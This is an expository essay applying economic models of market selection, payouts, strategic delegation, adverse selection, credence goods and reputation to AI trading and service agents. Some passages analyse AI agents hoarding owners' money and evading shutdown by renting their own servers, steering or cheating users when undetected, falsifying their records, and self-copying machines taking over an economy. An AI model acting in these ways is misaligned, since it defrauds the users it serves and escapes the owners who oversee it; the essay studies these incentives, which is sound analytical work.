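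In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) argue that restricting trade can make people better off when they disagree about the facts. In their example, two people with logarithmic utility bet on which of two states will occur. One thinks the first state has a 60% probability and the other thinks 40%. In a complete market, each ends up with 60% of the total output in the state they think more likely and 40% in the other. If the true probability is between about 45% and 55%, both would be better off with half the output in either state. They both agree to the bet only because at least one of them is wrong. A loyal trading agent would advise a mistaken principal against such a bet, even if the principal were keen to make it.

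### Separating risk from saving

Most of these models assume preferences in which a single number determines both how much risk a trader takes and how much the trader's saving responds to expected returns. Recursive preferences, which are widely used in finance, let the two vary separately. The saving response then depends on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. A trader who expects higher returns saves more if this elasticity is above one and less if it is below one.

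Borovička uses these preferences to study a trader who has lost almost everything. If the trader's wealth then grows faster than everyone else's, the trader recovers and survives. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* separates three effects of optimism on that growth. An optimist holds more of the risky asset, and so earns more for bearing risk but loses some growth to volatility. The third effect is on saving, which depends on the return the optimist expects, even if it never arrives. With an elasticity above one, someone who wrongly expects very high returns saves a lot, and this can make up for poor investments.

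The same effect can rescue the accurate trader. If the optimist owns nearly everything, prices look wrong to the accurate trader, who expects high returns from betting against them and also saves more. Both can therefore survive indefinitely. QuantEcon gives an example in which the optimist overestimates growth by half a percentage point a year, output has a volatility of 2% and the elasticity is about 1.5:

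| Risk aversion of both traders | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.39 | One trader takes over, and luck decides which |
| 0.39 to 1.47 | The accurate trader takes over |
| 1.47 to 10.7 | Both survive |
| Above 10.7 | The optimist takes over |

At very low risk aversion, a trader who falls behind makes increasingly risky bets and usually falls further behind, so an early lead tends to be permanent. At high risk aversion, both traders hold similar portfolios and the reward for bearing risk is large, so the optimist benefits from holding more of the risky asset. Standard preferences would fix risk aversion at 0.67 in this example, a level at which the accurate trader wins.

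These results depend heavily on the elasticity. If it is 0.5, the optimist needs a risk aversion above about 9.6 to be sure of surviving. But when the elasticity is high enough, Borovička finds that even a trader with extremely inaccurate beliefs can coexist with one whose beliefs are exactly right. A developer can set an AI agent's position limits separately from its rule for reinvesting profits, so the link between risk and saving in standard preferences need not hold for these agents.

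### When every copy makes the same choice

In the five-round contest, each agent had its own coin. If all 1,000 had bet on the same tosses, there would have been a 7.8% chance that they all finished with £32, and otherwise all would have gone broke. Kuhle (2015) argues in *Darwinian Adverse Selection* that rational agents expose themselves to this kind of shared risk. Suppose people must choose between a sound ferry and a leaking one. All rational passengers board the sound ferry, while irrational passengers board either. If the sound ferry sinks and the leaking one doesn't, only irrational passengers survive.

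In Kuhle's model, firms choose between two technologies in every round. The better one is right with a probability above one half, say 90%, and every firm that picks the wrong one fails. Rational firms always choose the better technology, so they all survive or fail together. The chance that any are left is 35% after ten rounds and 0.5% after 50. Firms that choose the better technology only 90% of the time each have a lower chance of surviving a round (82%), but in every round some of them make the right choice.

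This conclusion requires an unlimited supply of firms. If 1,000 firms of the mixed type started and nobody replaced the failures, the expected number left after 50 rounds would be 0.05. The argument works better if survivors multiply and refill the population. A type that chooses the better technology a fraction $\phi$ of the time then keeps $\phi$ of its members when that technology is right and $1-\phi$ when it is wrong. The fastest-growing type sets $\phi$ equal to the true probability, here 90%, which is the Kelly rule applied to numbers of firms instead of money. A single firm with no copies still has the best chance of surviving if it always chooses the better technology.

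Rational fund managers can still all fail together when they can spread their money over an unlimited number of assets. In Kuhle's analysis, they all hold the same diversified portfolio, so a severe enough crash closes all their funds at once. Some managers who each picked a single asset at random will survive because their asset held up. Copies of one AI model are likely to reason alike, so a developer who wants some of them to survive a crash may have to make them differ deliberately.

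### A market that needs some bad traders

In the models so far, mistaken traders survive because of their own portfolios or savings, but they might also survive because accurate traders make the market safer for them. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) models a population in which some traders are disciplined and the rest follow emotions, trends or rules of thumb. Disciplined traders profit from the others' mistakes, so they do best when they are rare. The other traders benefit from the disciplined ones, who keep prices closer to true values and make it easier to buy and sell.

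Each group grows in proportion to its success, under the replicator dynamics. With these benefits in both directions and moderate differences in cost, the population settles at

$$x^* = \frac{\theta}{b+d}$$

where $\theta$ is the advantage of disciplined traders when they are very rare, $b$ measures how much they gain from the presence of undisciplined traders, and $d$ measures how much undisciplined traders gain from them. In Zhang's example, $\theta$ is 0.6, $b$ is 1 and $d$ is 0.6, so disciplined traders make up 37.5% of the market in the long run. AI that lowers the cost of disciplined trading raises this share gradually, but it eliminates undisciplined traders only if the cost advantage exceeds a threshold, which is also 0.6 in this example.

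If each group instead makes conditions worse for the other, the same 37.5% becomes a tipping point: disciplined traders take over if their share is above it and disappear if it is below. Zhang suggests that AI could cause such a switch if many traders use similar data and models and react the same way at the same time.

Zhang assumes these benefits rather than deriving them from trades and prices, so the model shows that coexistence is possible under certain payoffs but not that real markets have those payoffs. In 2008, Blume and Easley similarly criticized earlier models that combined one-period gains with replicator dynamics. They regarded this approach as a simple special case at best. Zhang also leaves modeling AI traders as a separate group for future work.

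### Which assumptions fit AI agents

Developers and users often have to choose between agents after a few weeks or months, so the five-round contest is more relevant than the infinite market. If the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues had offered all-or-nothing bets, for instance, copying the most profitable survivors would have meant copying gamblers. But AI agents are easier to test than human traders. A developer can run the same agent 1,000 times in a simulation and see that 922 runs end in ruin, or read its records and see that it staked everything five times, but someone who sees only last quarter's profit can't do either.

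The survival theorems also assume that no trader would risk being left with nothing. But an AI agent may have limited liability, so losses beyond a certain point fall on someone else. Suppose 1,000 agents each have £10 of their own and borrow £90 without interest. Each stakes the full £100 on a bet that has a 10% chance of doubling the money and otherwise loses it all. The 100 winners repay their loans and keep £110 each, so the agents' combined wealth rises from £10,000 to £11,000, while the lenders lose £81,000. Bets this bad can increase the agents' share of wealth as long as lenders keep offering the same terms.

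Missing markets are probably normal outside finance. There is no market for betting on whether a travel agent's hotel recommendation will suit a particular family or whether a contract clause will cause trouble in three years. An agent with better judgment therefore can't take wealth from a worse one by betting against it. It can gain only if customers notice the difference and switch.

Access to capital is also unequal, so an inaccurate agent with a rich sponsor can survive many losses while an accurate agent with little money can't place large bets. A sponsor can also spread risk in ways that individual users can't. If a developer gives £1 of its own money to each of 1,000 agents that stake everything on independent tosses, it can expect to have about £2,490 in total after five rounds, compared with about £1,220 if the agents follow the Kelly rule. If the money belongs to 1,000 separate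 users instead, the expected total is the same, but about 922 of them lose everything.

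## Models of agents who act for an owner

The traders in these models keep what they win. An agent that works for someone else has to hand over some of its winnings, so it has less to grow with. Pursuing exactly what its owner wants can also make it fall behind a rival with a more aggressive goal.

### What payouts cost

Suppose two agents start with £100 each and earn 10% a period. The first reinvests everything, while the second gives its owner 4% of its wealth at the end of every period, so its wealth grows by 5.6% a period. After 50 periods, the first agent has £11,739 and the second has £1,525. The second agent's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to about 11.5%. To keep its share, it would have had to earn about 14.6% a period.

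The agent that pays out may still be the more loyal one, because its principal has received £1,119 in payouts and may have needed the money for rent. But if the principal preferred to let the money grow, a loyal agent would have kept it invested.

This is the same reinvestment effect as in the survival index, where payouts to an owner count as consumption. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) extends it to firms that earn different returns. In the paper's model, firms have no lenders or outside investors, so they can grow only by reinvesting revenue. Each firm has one owner, who decides how much to take out. Survival depends on $\beta R$, the owner's discount factor multiplied by the return on the last pound invested. If one firm's $\beta R$ stays clearly above another's, the second firm's share of capital shrinks to zero. When owners are equally patient,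 firms that maximise profit drive out firms that consistently earn less.

This version covers a shopping agent whose commissions rise with the number of copies. Suppose steering purchases raises an agent's return from 10% to 12%. If its owner takes out 4% of its wealth each period, its wealth grows by 7.5%. An honest agent that earns 10% and whose owner takes out only 2% grows its wealth by 7.8%, so it eventually becomes the richer of the two. If both owners took out the same percentage, the steering agent would become richer.

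### Why firms that maximise payouts fail

That model has no risk. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, add risk and bankruptcy and prove that a firm that maximises payouts to its owners is certain to fail eventually.

In their model, a firm's capital at time $t$ is

$$Y(t) = y + X(t) - W(t)$$

where $y$ is its starting cash, $X(t)$ is everything it has earned so far and $W(t)$ is everything it has paid out. Earnings fluctuate around a trend, as if the firm received a small, normally distributed gain or loss at every instant. The manager continually chooses the average $m$ and the variance $s$ of these earnings from a set of options, which may depend on how much capital the firm has. Owners can take money out but can't put more in, and the firm fails the first time its capital reaches zero. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value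 of all payouts up to the time of failure $T$, discounted at the interest rate $r$:

$$E\int_0^T e^{-rt}\,dW(t)$$

They make three assumptions about the firm's options:

- The set of options is closed and bounded at every level of capital, and one option with positive average earnings is always available.
- Every option carries some risk.
- Returns are decreasing, in the sense that an extra pound of capital raises the best available average earnings by less than the interest rate.

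They also assume that the firm's value to its owners varies smoothly with its capital.

The policy that maximises profit is then a barrier. The firm pays the owner nothing while its capital is below some level $b^*$ and immediately pays out anything above it. An extra pound in the firm earns money and protects against bankruptcy, but the protection matters less as reserves grow, and above $b^*$ the pound is worth more paid out to the owner. Since the firm's capital never exceeds $b^*$, a long enough run of losses will eventually ruin it. Dutta and Radner show that the expected time to failure is finite.

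The firm's life can still be long. Take a business that earns £10,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of £20,000, and whose owner discounts the future at 5% a year. Dutta and Radner's formulas put the barrier at about £84,000, and a firm that starts there lasts 121 years on average. If the owner discounts at 20% a year, the barrier drops to £36,000 and the average life to six and a half years. The theorem is therefore much more relevant to agents with impatient owners.

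Now suppose that the same business starts with £84,000 but pays its owner a flat £5,000 a year, whatever happens. When the annual payout $w$ is less than average earnings, the probability of never failing is

$$1 - e^{-2(m-w)y/s}$$

which is 88% here. Reserves tend to grow, so each year the firm survives makes it safer. But to an owner who discounts at 5%, these payouts are worth less than £100,000, compared with £200,000 under the barrier policy. The owner gives up more than half the value of the business in exchange for its likely immortality.

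If new firms of both kinds keep arriving, the immortal ones accumulate while the payout-maximisers keep failing, so the share of payout-maximisers among existing firms falls to zero. An agent may have survived for a long time by keeping money its owner would rather have had.

### Where new capital comes from

But owners and investors decide where new capital goes. In the first example, the principal's £1,119 need not leave the competition. If the principal puts every payout into new copies of the same agent, that type of agent grows by 10% a period, as fast as its rival. It loses share only to the extent that the principal spends the money on something else. Other investors may also prefer agents with a record of paying out. Selection by choice can then make up for what the agent loses under selection by wealth.

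Dutta and Radner consider this reply. They add a market in which entrepreneurs offer payout plans and investors, who care only about expected returns, fund the best ones. A firm's potential rate of return is what it would give investors per pound if it maximised payouts. If investors can get the highest potential rate in the market, they fund only payout-maximisers.

But investors usually have to accept less, because the best firms can't absorb all their money. A firm that could return £1.50 per pound when the market requires only £1.20 has 30p of slack. Its manager could follow the barrier policy but leave the 30p in the firm as a reserve instead of taking it as pay. This firm may still have money when a pure payout-maximiser would have failed, and it can then switch to a small fixed payout and possibly survive forever. In Dutta and Radner's model, such slack exists if firms differ enough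 in productivity, or if starting a firm involves no unrecoverable costs.

With such costs, the slack disappears only if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. AI agents may come closer to this than any human business. But a developer normally keeps its best weights private, and a copy of the weights doesn't come with the original's customers or payment accounts. Dutta and Radner show that even a short delay before others can copy the best firm leaves some slack.

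Even with instant copying, the funded firms would fail one by one, and investors would replace them with similar firms. These failures may matter little for AI agents, because a principal who is happy with a bankrupt agent can restart it with the same weights and prompt. Dutta and Radner describe a similar case, in which a firm that can raise new money after each crisis can keep going until refinancing becomes too expensive.

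Owners can also remove an agent that hoards. Dutta and Radner point out that shareholders might take over a firm that accumulates too much, although the expense of a takeover battle would protect its manager. Switching off an AI agent normally costs almost nothing, so hoarding should be a worse strategy for it than for a manager. The threat of removal is weaker if the agent rents its own servers and its owner has lost the passwords.

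All of this assumes that investors can judge who deserves capital. In Blume and Easley's 2002 paper, adding a capital market makes selection act on investors instead of firms. If every investor forecasts correctly, bad firms never get funded, so selection has none to remove, but investors who forecast wrongly can keep bad firms in business.

Blume and Easley give an example with three technologies. The third produces only 80% as much as the second from the same inputs. One investor always expects the prices that would hold if everyone forecast correctly, and divides their money between the first two technologies. These forecasts come true only if that investor owns all the wealth. The other investor puts 87.5% into the first technology and wastes the rest on the third. When the first investor is much richer, the first technology is usually short of capital and pays more than the second, which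 more than makes up for the waste. Under the investment rule Blume and Easley chose for the first investor, the wasteful investor disappears only if the first investor starts with at least 99.94% of all wealth.

In a model by Ely and Szentes (2023), which Hadfield and Koh summarise, machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than normal. People decide which machines to buy, but they can't reliably tell the mutants from the others, so they can't direct their money to the machines that would serve them. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, machines produce only more machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

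### Hiring an agent with a different goal

So far, owners have lost ground because they want to spend some of their money. They can also lose ground by pursuing the right goal too openly. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people can gain by committing to a goal other than their own, because the commitment changes what others do. John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, applied this idea, now known as strategic delegation, to firms with hired managers. In Fershtman and Judd's model, as Bloomfield describes it in a dissertation on executive pay, the owners want profit, and they begin by deciding how much to reward their managers for profits and how much for revenue. The managers then learn each other's contracts and choose how much to sell.

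A simple case is a Cournot market, in which sellers choose quantities and the price adjusts until everything is sold. Suppose two agents sell the same product in quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and each unit sells for $12 - q_1 - q_2$ more than it costs to make. The first owner tells its agent to act as if it received a bonus of $k$ for every unit sold, on top of the profit. The bonus exists only in the agent's goal and costs the owner nothing. The agent maximises

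$$(12 - q_1 - q_2)\,q_1 + k\,q_1$$

and its best choice is

$$q_1 = \frac{12 + k - q_2}{2}$$

The rival's best choice has the same form. Without bonuses, each agent sells 4 units at a margin of 4, and each owner earns 16.

If only the first owner uses a bonus, its best choice is 3. Its agent then sells 6 units. The rival knows that more sales would push the price down, so it cuts back to 3. The margin falls to 3, and the owners earn 18 and 9. The first owner has gained by giving its agent a goal that the owner doesn't share.

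The second owner can do the same. If each owner chooses the best bonus given the other's, both set it at 2.4. Each agent then sells 4.8 units at a margin of 2.4, and each owner earns 11.52, compared with 16 when both agents maximised profit. An owner who drops the bonus while the rival keeps it earns only 10.24, and the rival earns 17.92. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did.

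Customers benefit from this contest because the agents sell more at a lower price, but that result depends on how firms compete. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, finds that when agents choose prices instead of quantities, delegation makes the outcome more collusive. Suppose agents have no costs, and the number of units each sells is 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Agents that maximise profit charge £4 and earn £32 each. An owner can gain by making its agent less aggressive, since the rival responds to a higher price by raising its own. When each owner sets the goal that earns it the most profit given the other's choice, prices rise to £4.36 and profits to £33.32. Competition between such agents therefore doesn't always favour the one that wins the most customers.

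Owners don't have to plan this. In Brady's *Sales or Profits* (2025), managers choose for themselves whether to pursue profits or sales before they set quantities. Brady also cites an earlier result that a weakly governed firm may outperform a strongly governed one. A manager who ignores instructions and pursues sales could make the owner richer, provided that rivals know about it and produce less in response.

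Overconfidence can give a financial trader an advantage over a rational rival. *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree* (Kyle and Wang, 1997) models two traders with private information whose trades move the price. Each has a reason to hold back, because heavy trading gives away part of the advantage that information provides. An overconfident trader holds back less, and the other responds by trading less. The overconfident trader can then earn more than its rational rival, and more than it would earn if it were rational. For some parameter values, two competing funds face a prisoner's dilemma and both hire overconfident managers.

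In the model by De Long and colleagues, overconfident noise traders profit by taking more risk in a large market. Here an overconfident trader profits because a rival trades less, so the market must have few informed traders. The survival index omits this source of profit because it assumes that traders ignore their own effect on prices.

### Goals that rivals can and cannot see

Strategic delegation works only if the rival reacts to the agent's goal. If the first agent has a bonus of 3 but the second assumes that it is facing an ordinary profit-maximiser, the second still sells 4 units. The first sells 5.5, the margin falls to 2.5, and the first owner earns less than if it had left the goal alone:

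| Goals | Units sold | Owners' profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents maximise profit | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| One has a bonus of 3, and the rival knows | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| One has a bonus of 3, and the rival doesn't know | 5.5 and 4 | 13.75 and 10 |
| Both have the best bonus, and both know | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

In models of the evolution of preferences, an approach Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992, nobody chooses the goals. Individuals pursue whatever goals they have, and the material results determine which goals spread.

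Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, model two large populations whose members meet in random pairs and play a game. Each player maximises its real payoff plus a distortion, such as altruism, spite, overconfidence or a concern for status. The distortion can be of any strength, including zero. Players know each other's goals, and types with higher real payoffs become more common. They prove that in almost every such game, and for almost every family of distortions, some amount of distortion raises a player's real payoff, so the population never settles on players who maximise only their real payoffs.

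The Cournot market shows why. A bonus of 0.3 moves the agent only slightly away from its best quantity. Profit is nearly flat around its maximum, so this shift lowers the first owner's profit by just 0.02 if the rival doesn't react. But a rival that knows about the bonus cuts its own sales, which leaves the first owner 0.38 better off overall. For small distortions, this loss grows with the square of the distortion, while the gain from the rival's reaction grows in proportion to it.

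The theorem doesn't predict which distortion will spread. Heifetz and colleagues note that if a little altruism helps a player in some game, a little spite usually hurts, and vice versa. Their proof covers only games in which players can vary their actions continuously, but it extends to delegation. In almost every such game, a player can gain by hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from their own.

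Most of this advantage disappears when players can't observe each other's goals. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that the outcomes that last in this case are Nash equilibria of the real game, meaning that no player could get a higher real payoff by acting differently. An aggressive agent that its rivals don't recognise sells more than is most profitable.

Small distortions of the agent's goal can survive when the rival sees that goal only some of the time. Suppose the rival has a 10% chance of seeing the goal and otherwise assumes that the agent maximises profit, and suppose the agent knows whether the rival has seen it. A bonus of 0.3 then raises the owner's average profit by about 0.02, while a bonus of 3 lowers it by about 1.8. Heifetz and colleagues find in an example of their own that a population can still stay away from pure payoff maximisation when players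 observe preferences imperfectly. They couldn't prove this in general, because games with hidden information often have many equilibria that lie close together.

Some evidence from companies fits the theory. Bloomfield finds that firms adjust their production when rivals disclose that they tie executives' pay to revenue, but finds no similar evidence when rivals keep such contracts private.

Hidden aggression can still spread if selection compares rivals directly. In the table, the unrecognised aggressive agent reduces its owner's profit by 2.25 and the rival's by 6, so its owner's share of their combined profit rises from 50% to 58%. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors* calls this behaviour "spiteful" and shows that it can help a firm with market power outlast profit-maximisers. The advantage depends on having few competitors. If the same agent is one of thousands in separate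 markets, it earns less than most of the others, which earn 16.

### Whether AI agents' goals are visible

Owners can choose an AI agent's goals more freely than they can hire a human with the right temperament. Hadfield and Koh describe a possible "preference selection game", in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain with each other. An owner often does best with an agent that seems less desperate for a deal. If two agents are dividing £100 and one is known to refuse anything below £70, the other can only accept £30 or walk away. If both owners choose such agents, they reach no deal and get nothing. Hadfield and Koh warn of this kind of race to the bottom.

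But the goal has an effect only if the rival knows about it, and the goals of current AI agents are hard to discover. Hadfield and Koh note that system prompts are generally hidden and that training leaves a model's goals opaque even to its developers. They also cite work that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences. A rival could study an agent's past behaviour, which would be easier if the agent had made thousands of similar deals. It could also test the underlying model if the weights were public, but it still wouldn't know the agent's system prompt.

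Even a published prompt may not be convincing, because the owner can change it in seconds. In the Cournot market, an owner who announces a bonus of 3 and persuades the rival to sell only 3 units would do best to secretly remove the bonus. The agent would then sell 4.5 units, and the owner would earn 20.25 instead of 18. A sensible rival would expect this and ignore the announcement. The owner needs a way to prove which prompt is running and that nobody can change it during the contest.

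AI agents could also become much easier to read than people. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that read each other's source code before acting, which lets them make commitments such as "cooperate if the other program is the same as this one". Two agents can then cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In the Cournot market, this could raise each owner's profit from 11.52 to 16. But the agents could also agree to sell only 3 units each, which would raise each owner's profit to 18 and make customers pay more than before.

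### When a distorted goal is loyal

An agent that values sales for their own sake can be loyal even though it doesn't share its owner's goal. Loyalty depends on what the owner would want if fully informed, and an owner who understands the Cournot market would choose the agent that earns 18. The agent would be disloyal if someone else had set its goal for their own benefit, such as a developer that wanted more transactions because it charged a fee on each one.

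The plan still conflicts with the owner's interest at the moment of the sale. Once the rival has cut back to 3 units, the owner would earn more if the agent sold 4.5 instead of 6. An agent that always did what was best for its owner from that point on would sell 4.5, but a rival that knew this would not have cut back. The owner therefore benefits only if the agent will keep to the plan even when the owner would prefer it not to. If the rival can't see the agent's goal, keeping to the plan has no benefit, and a loyal agent would tell its owner that the bonus is losing money.

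A distorted belief is more dangerous than a distorted goal because it also affects the agent's advice. A fund might gain from an overconfident manager's trades but rely on the same manager's estimate of how much it could lose. With AI agents, the fund could use one agent to trade and another with accurate beliefs to report on the risks.

Owners can also end up poorer even if every agent is loyal. Suppose a developer offers the aggressive agent to both firms in the Cournot market for a fee. Once one firm has it, the other would pay up to 1.28 per period for one too, because it would earn 11.52 with the agent and 10.24 without it. Both firms buy, both agents do what their owners want, and each owner earns at least 4.48 less than if the product had never existed.

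## Models in which customers choose between agents

The firms in the Cournot market can judge their agents' performance from their accounts. Most people who use an AI agent have no such measure, and they can apply pressure only by switching to another agent. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes demand for agents as derived demand, meaning that people use an agent only for what it gets them, such as a good gas grill at a good price. Demand can therefore keep agents loyal only if users can tell whether they got what they wanted, and if a developer would lose more when those users leave than it gains by cheating them.

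### Agents that look alike

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) showed how a market can collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, but the same arithmetic works for agents. Suppose a shopping agent costs its developer between £0 and £20 a month to run, with every cost in that range equally common, and that agents that cost more to run are better because they search more shops. Each agent is worth one and a half times its running cost to a user, so for every agent there is a fee that would suit both the user and the developer.

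But users can't tell the agents apart. If the going fee is £12, developers withdraw agents that cost more than £12 to run. The remaining agents cost £6 to run on average and are worth £9 on average to users, so nobody will pay £12. If the fee drops to £9, developers withdraw more of the good agents, and the rest are worth £6.75 on average. This process, which economists call adverse selection, repeats at every fee until trade stops.

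The market survives if agents are worth more than twice their running cost, and software is often that cheap to run. A likelier danger is that disloyal agents undercut loyal ones. For example, an agent that earns commissions by steering its users can charge them a lower fee. Shahidi and colleagues think advertising may fund agents entirely if extra quality soon stops mattering much to users.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the ideas of adverse selection and moral hazard to language-model agents. Adverse selection arises when a principal can't tell what an agent is like before hiring it, and moral hazard arises when the principal can't watch what the agent does afterwards. A benchmark score may reduce adverse selection by measuring what an agent can do, but it is weak evidence of what the agent will do for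 a particular user once hired.

### Services that nobody can check afterwards

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence goods for services whose quality the buyer can't judge even after receiving them, unlike a used car, whose buyer soon finds out whether it is any good. If an agent reviews a contract and reports no problems, the user may not learn for years whether it read the document properly.

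*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways an expert can cheat a customer. Undertreatment means doing too little, as when an agent skims a contract that needed careful reading. Overtreatment means doing more than the customer needs, as when an agent runs a long investigation to answer a simple question. Overcharging means billing for more than was done, as when an agent charges for a long investigation after doing only a quick search.

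How a seller can cheat a customer depends on what the customer can check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the common advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot of your car. The old part proves that the mechanic replaced something, but only someone who understands cars can tell whether it was worn out. Similarly, a log of an AI agent's actions can show that the agent opened forty documents, but most users won't know whether four would have been enough.

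In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the market keeps experts honest if three conditions hold. Customers must all be alike, it must be impractical to get a diagnosis from one expert and treatment from another, and customers must either be able to verify which treatment they received or have legal protection against receiving too little treatment. Experts then attract customers by committing to prices that remove the incentive to cheat.

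Suppose a quick answer costs a developer 10p and a long investigation costs £2, and users can verify which one they got. At prices of 60p and £2.50, the developer earns 50p either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. At 60p and £5, it earns £3 on every long investigation and will recommend too many. For a shopping agent, equal margins would mean taking the same commission from every shop. A flat subscription also removes the reason to do unnecessary work, but it rewards the agent that does the least unless the developer is liable for the consequences.

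Users of AI agents often can't make this calculation, because they see the prices but not the costs or the commissions. They also differ in expertise, and an agent may be able to tell from their questions who would notice a bad answer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. But a second opinion from another AI agent costs very little. It is most useful if the second agent runs on a different model, since two copies of one model may overlook the same clause in a contract.

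### When visible quality crowds out the rest

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 why rewarding the measurable part of a job may harm the rest of it. Suppose an AI agent has 10 units of computing for each task and divides them between presentation, $p$, which the user sees, and checking, $c$, which the user doesn't. The answer is worth $\sqrt{p}+\sqrt{c}$ to the user. An even split gives 4.47, while putting all 10 units into presentation gives 3.16. If people choose whichever agent's answers look best, agents that never check anything will win, and users will get 29% less value than they would from an even split.

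More competition worsens the conflict between presentation and accuracy, because an agent that puts even a little effort into checking its work falls behind. An employer can weaken the reward for visible work, for example by paying a fixed salary instead of a bonus. Thousands of separate customers can't agree to ignore how good an answer looks, but any of them could hire a second agent to check a sample of the first one's work. The conflict disappears if presentation and accuracy depend on the same skill, since choosing the best-looking answer then also selects the most accurate agent.

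### The reputation condition

Even when some cheating goes unnoticed, the risk of losing future business can make it unprofitable. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, examined when repeat business can enforce a promise that no court would enforce. In the simplest version, a developer earns a profit of $\pi$ per period from a customer if its agent serves the customer honestly. It can also make a one-time gain of $G$ by cheating. The customer notices with probability $q$ and, if so, leaves for good. With a discount factor of $\delta$, the future profit from this customer is worth

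$$\delta\pi + \delta^2\pi + \delta^3\pi + \dots = \frac{\delta\pi}{1-\delta}$$

Cheating puts this at risk with probability $q$, so honesty pays if

$$G \leq q\,\frac{\delta\pi}{1-\delta}$$

If a developer earns a profit of 1 per period from a customer and has a discount factor of 0.9, its future profit is worth 9. If cheating gains the developer 2, the customer must notice at least 2/9 of the time (about 22%) to deter it. The threshold is the same for a developer that plans to keep cheating until the customer notices.

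| Situation | Future profit at stake | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of 1, discount factor 0.9 | 9 | 22% |
| Profit falls to 0.5 | 4.5 | 44% |
| Customer has a 20% chance of leaving anyway each period | 2.57 | 78% |
| Developer wins the business back under a new name after three lost periods | 2.44 | 82% |
| Developer wins it back after two lost periods | 1.71 | Even 100% is too little |

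Klein and Leffler's solution is a price well above cost, which gives the seller future profit to lose. Such prices may be hard to sustain for AI agents. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to have less pricing power than human professionals because anyone with the software can copy it at almost no cost. In this example, if competition pushes profit below 0.22 per period, cheating is more profitable than honesty even when the customer always notices, so fierce price competition can make agents less honest.

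The condition also fails when a single betrayal is valuable enough. With 9 at stake, an agent benefits from any betrayal that gains it more than 9. It could serve its user well on hundreds of small purchases and then cheat on the sale of a house. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, observe that the better an agent serves its user, the more the user trusts and depends on it. Good service can therefore increase what the agent could gain by cheating later.

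An agent trained to be loyal would serve its user even if nobody could detect cheating. The reputation condition determines when a calculating developer will offer the same service. While the condition holds, the two agents behave alike, so customers have no reason to prefer either. Demand therefore selects for honest conduct where cheating might be discovered, but not for loyalty itself.

### New names and shared names

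A developer that can relaunch an exposed agent under a new name loses only the profit it misses while winning customers back. The last two rows of the table show the size of this effect. If winning customers back takes two periods, a developer still gains by cheating even when it is certain to be found out.

Carl Shapiro's 1983 model of reputation suggests a partial remedy. In that model, new sellers have to charge less than their costs until buyers learn that their goods are high quality, and they recover these losses by charging higher prices later. Starting again under a new name is expensive because the seller has to take the early losses again. But investors who are used to funding free products may be willing to cover those losses a second time.

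Another approach is to attach an agent's history to someone who can't easily change identity. Hadfield and Koh discuss registering every agent to a legally accountable person or company. Agents may also be able to erase or falsify their records. Hadfield and Koh summarise a model in which cooperation always breaks down if long-lived players can do this, and they raise the possibility of a market in these records, where a dishonest agent could buy a good reputation. Shahidi and colleagues warn that one person can run many fake identities, and that someone banned from a platform can open another account.

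However, one exposed failure may discredit every copy of an AI model, which gives its developer a strong reason to be honest. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of noticing if it cheats them, and a single public exposure drives them all away. If it cheats everyone, the chance that at least one notices is above 99.99%. A detection rate of about 0.025% per customer would make honesty more profitable than cheating, compared with 22% when each customer relies only on their own experience.

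This calculation assumes that customers notice cheating independently and that others believe them. If no customer could see the cheating, having 1,000 customers doesn't help. The developer also has more reason to hide failures, since it would lose 9,000 instead of 9 if one were exposed.

The incentive to be loyal is much weaker when several companies share a model that none of them owns. Suppose ten companies run shopping agents on the same model, and customers know only the model's name. An exposed betrayal costs the ten companies a combined 9 in future profit, spread evenly among them. The company that cheated loses 0.9 and keeps its gain of 2, so it would cheat even if exposure were certain. Akerlof argued more generally that when buyers judge sellers as a group, the returns to good quality go mostly to the group. An honest company would therefore want customers to know its own name as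 well as the model's.

### Agency rents

The profit that keeps an agent honest is a cost to its principal. Economists call this profit an agency rent, which is what an agent receives beyond the minimum it would accept, because the principal can't observe everything it does. Rauba and colleagues illustrate the underlying problem with a miner whose employer sees only whether the mine produces a large gold find. Suppose a large find happens two times in three if the miner works carefully and one time in three otherwise, and careful work costs the miner £10 in effort. Because care adds only a one-in-three chance of earning the bonus for a find, the bonus has to be at least £30 to make the effort worthwhile. At £30, a careful miner earns £20 on average for £10 of effort, so the rent is £10.

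Better information reduces the rent. If careful work succeeded nine times in ten and careless work one time in ten, a bonus of £12.50 would be enough, and the average rent would fall from £10 to £1.25.

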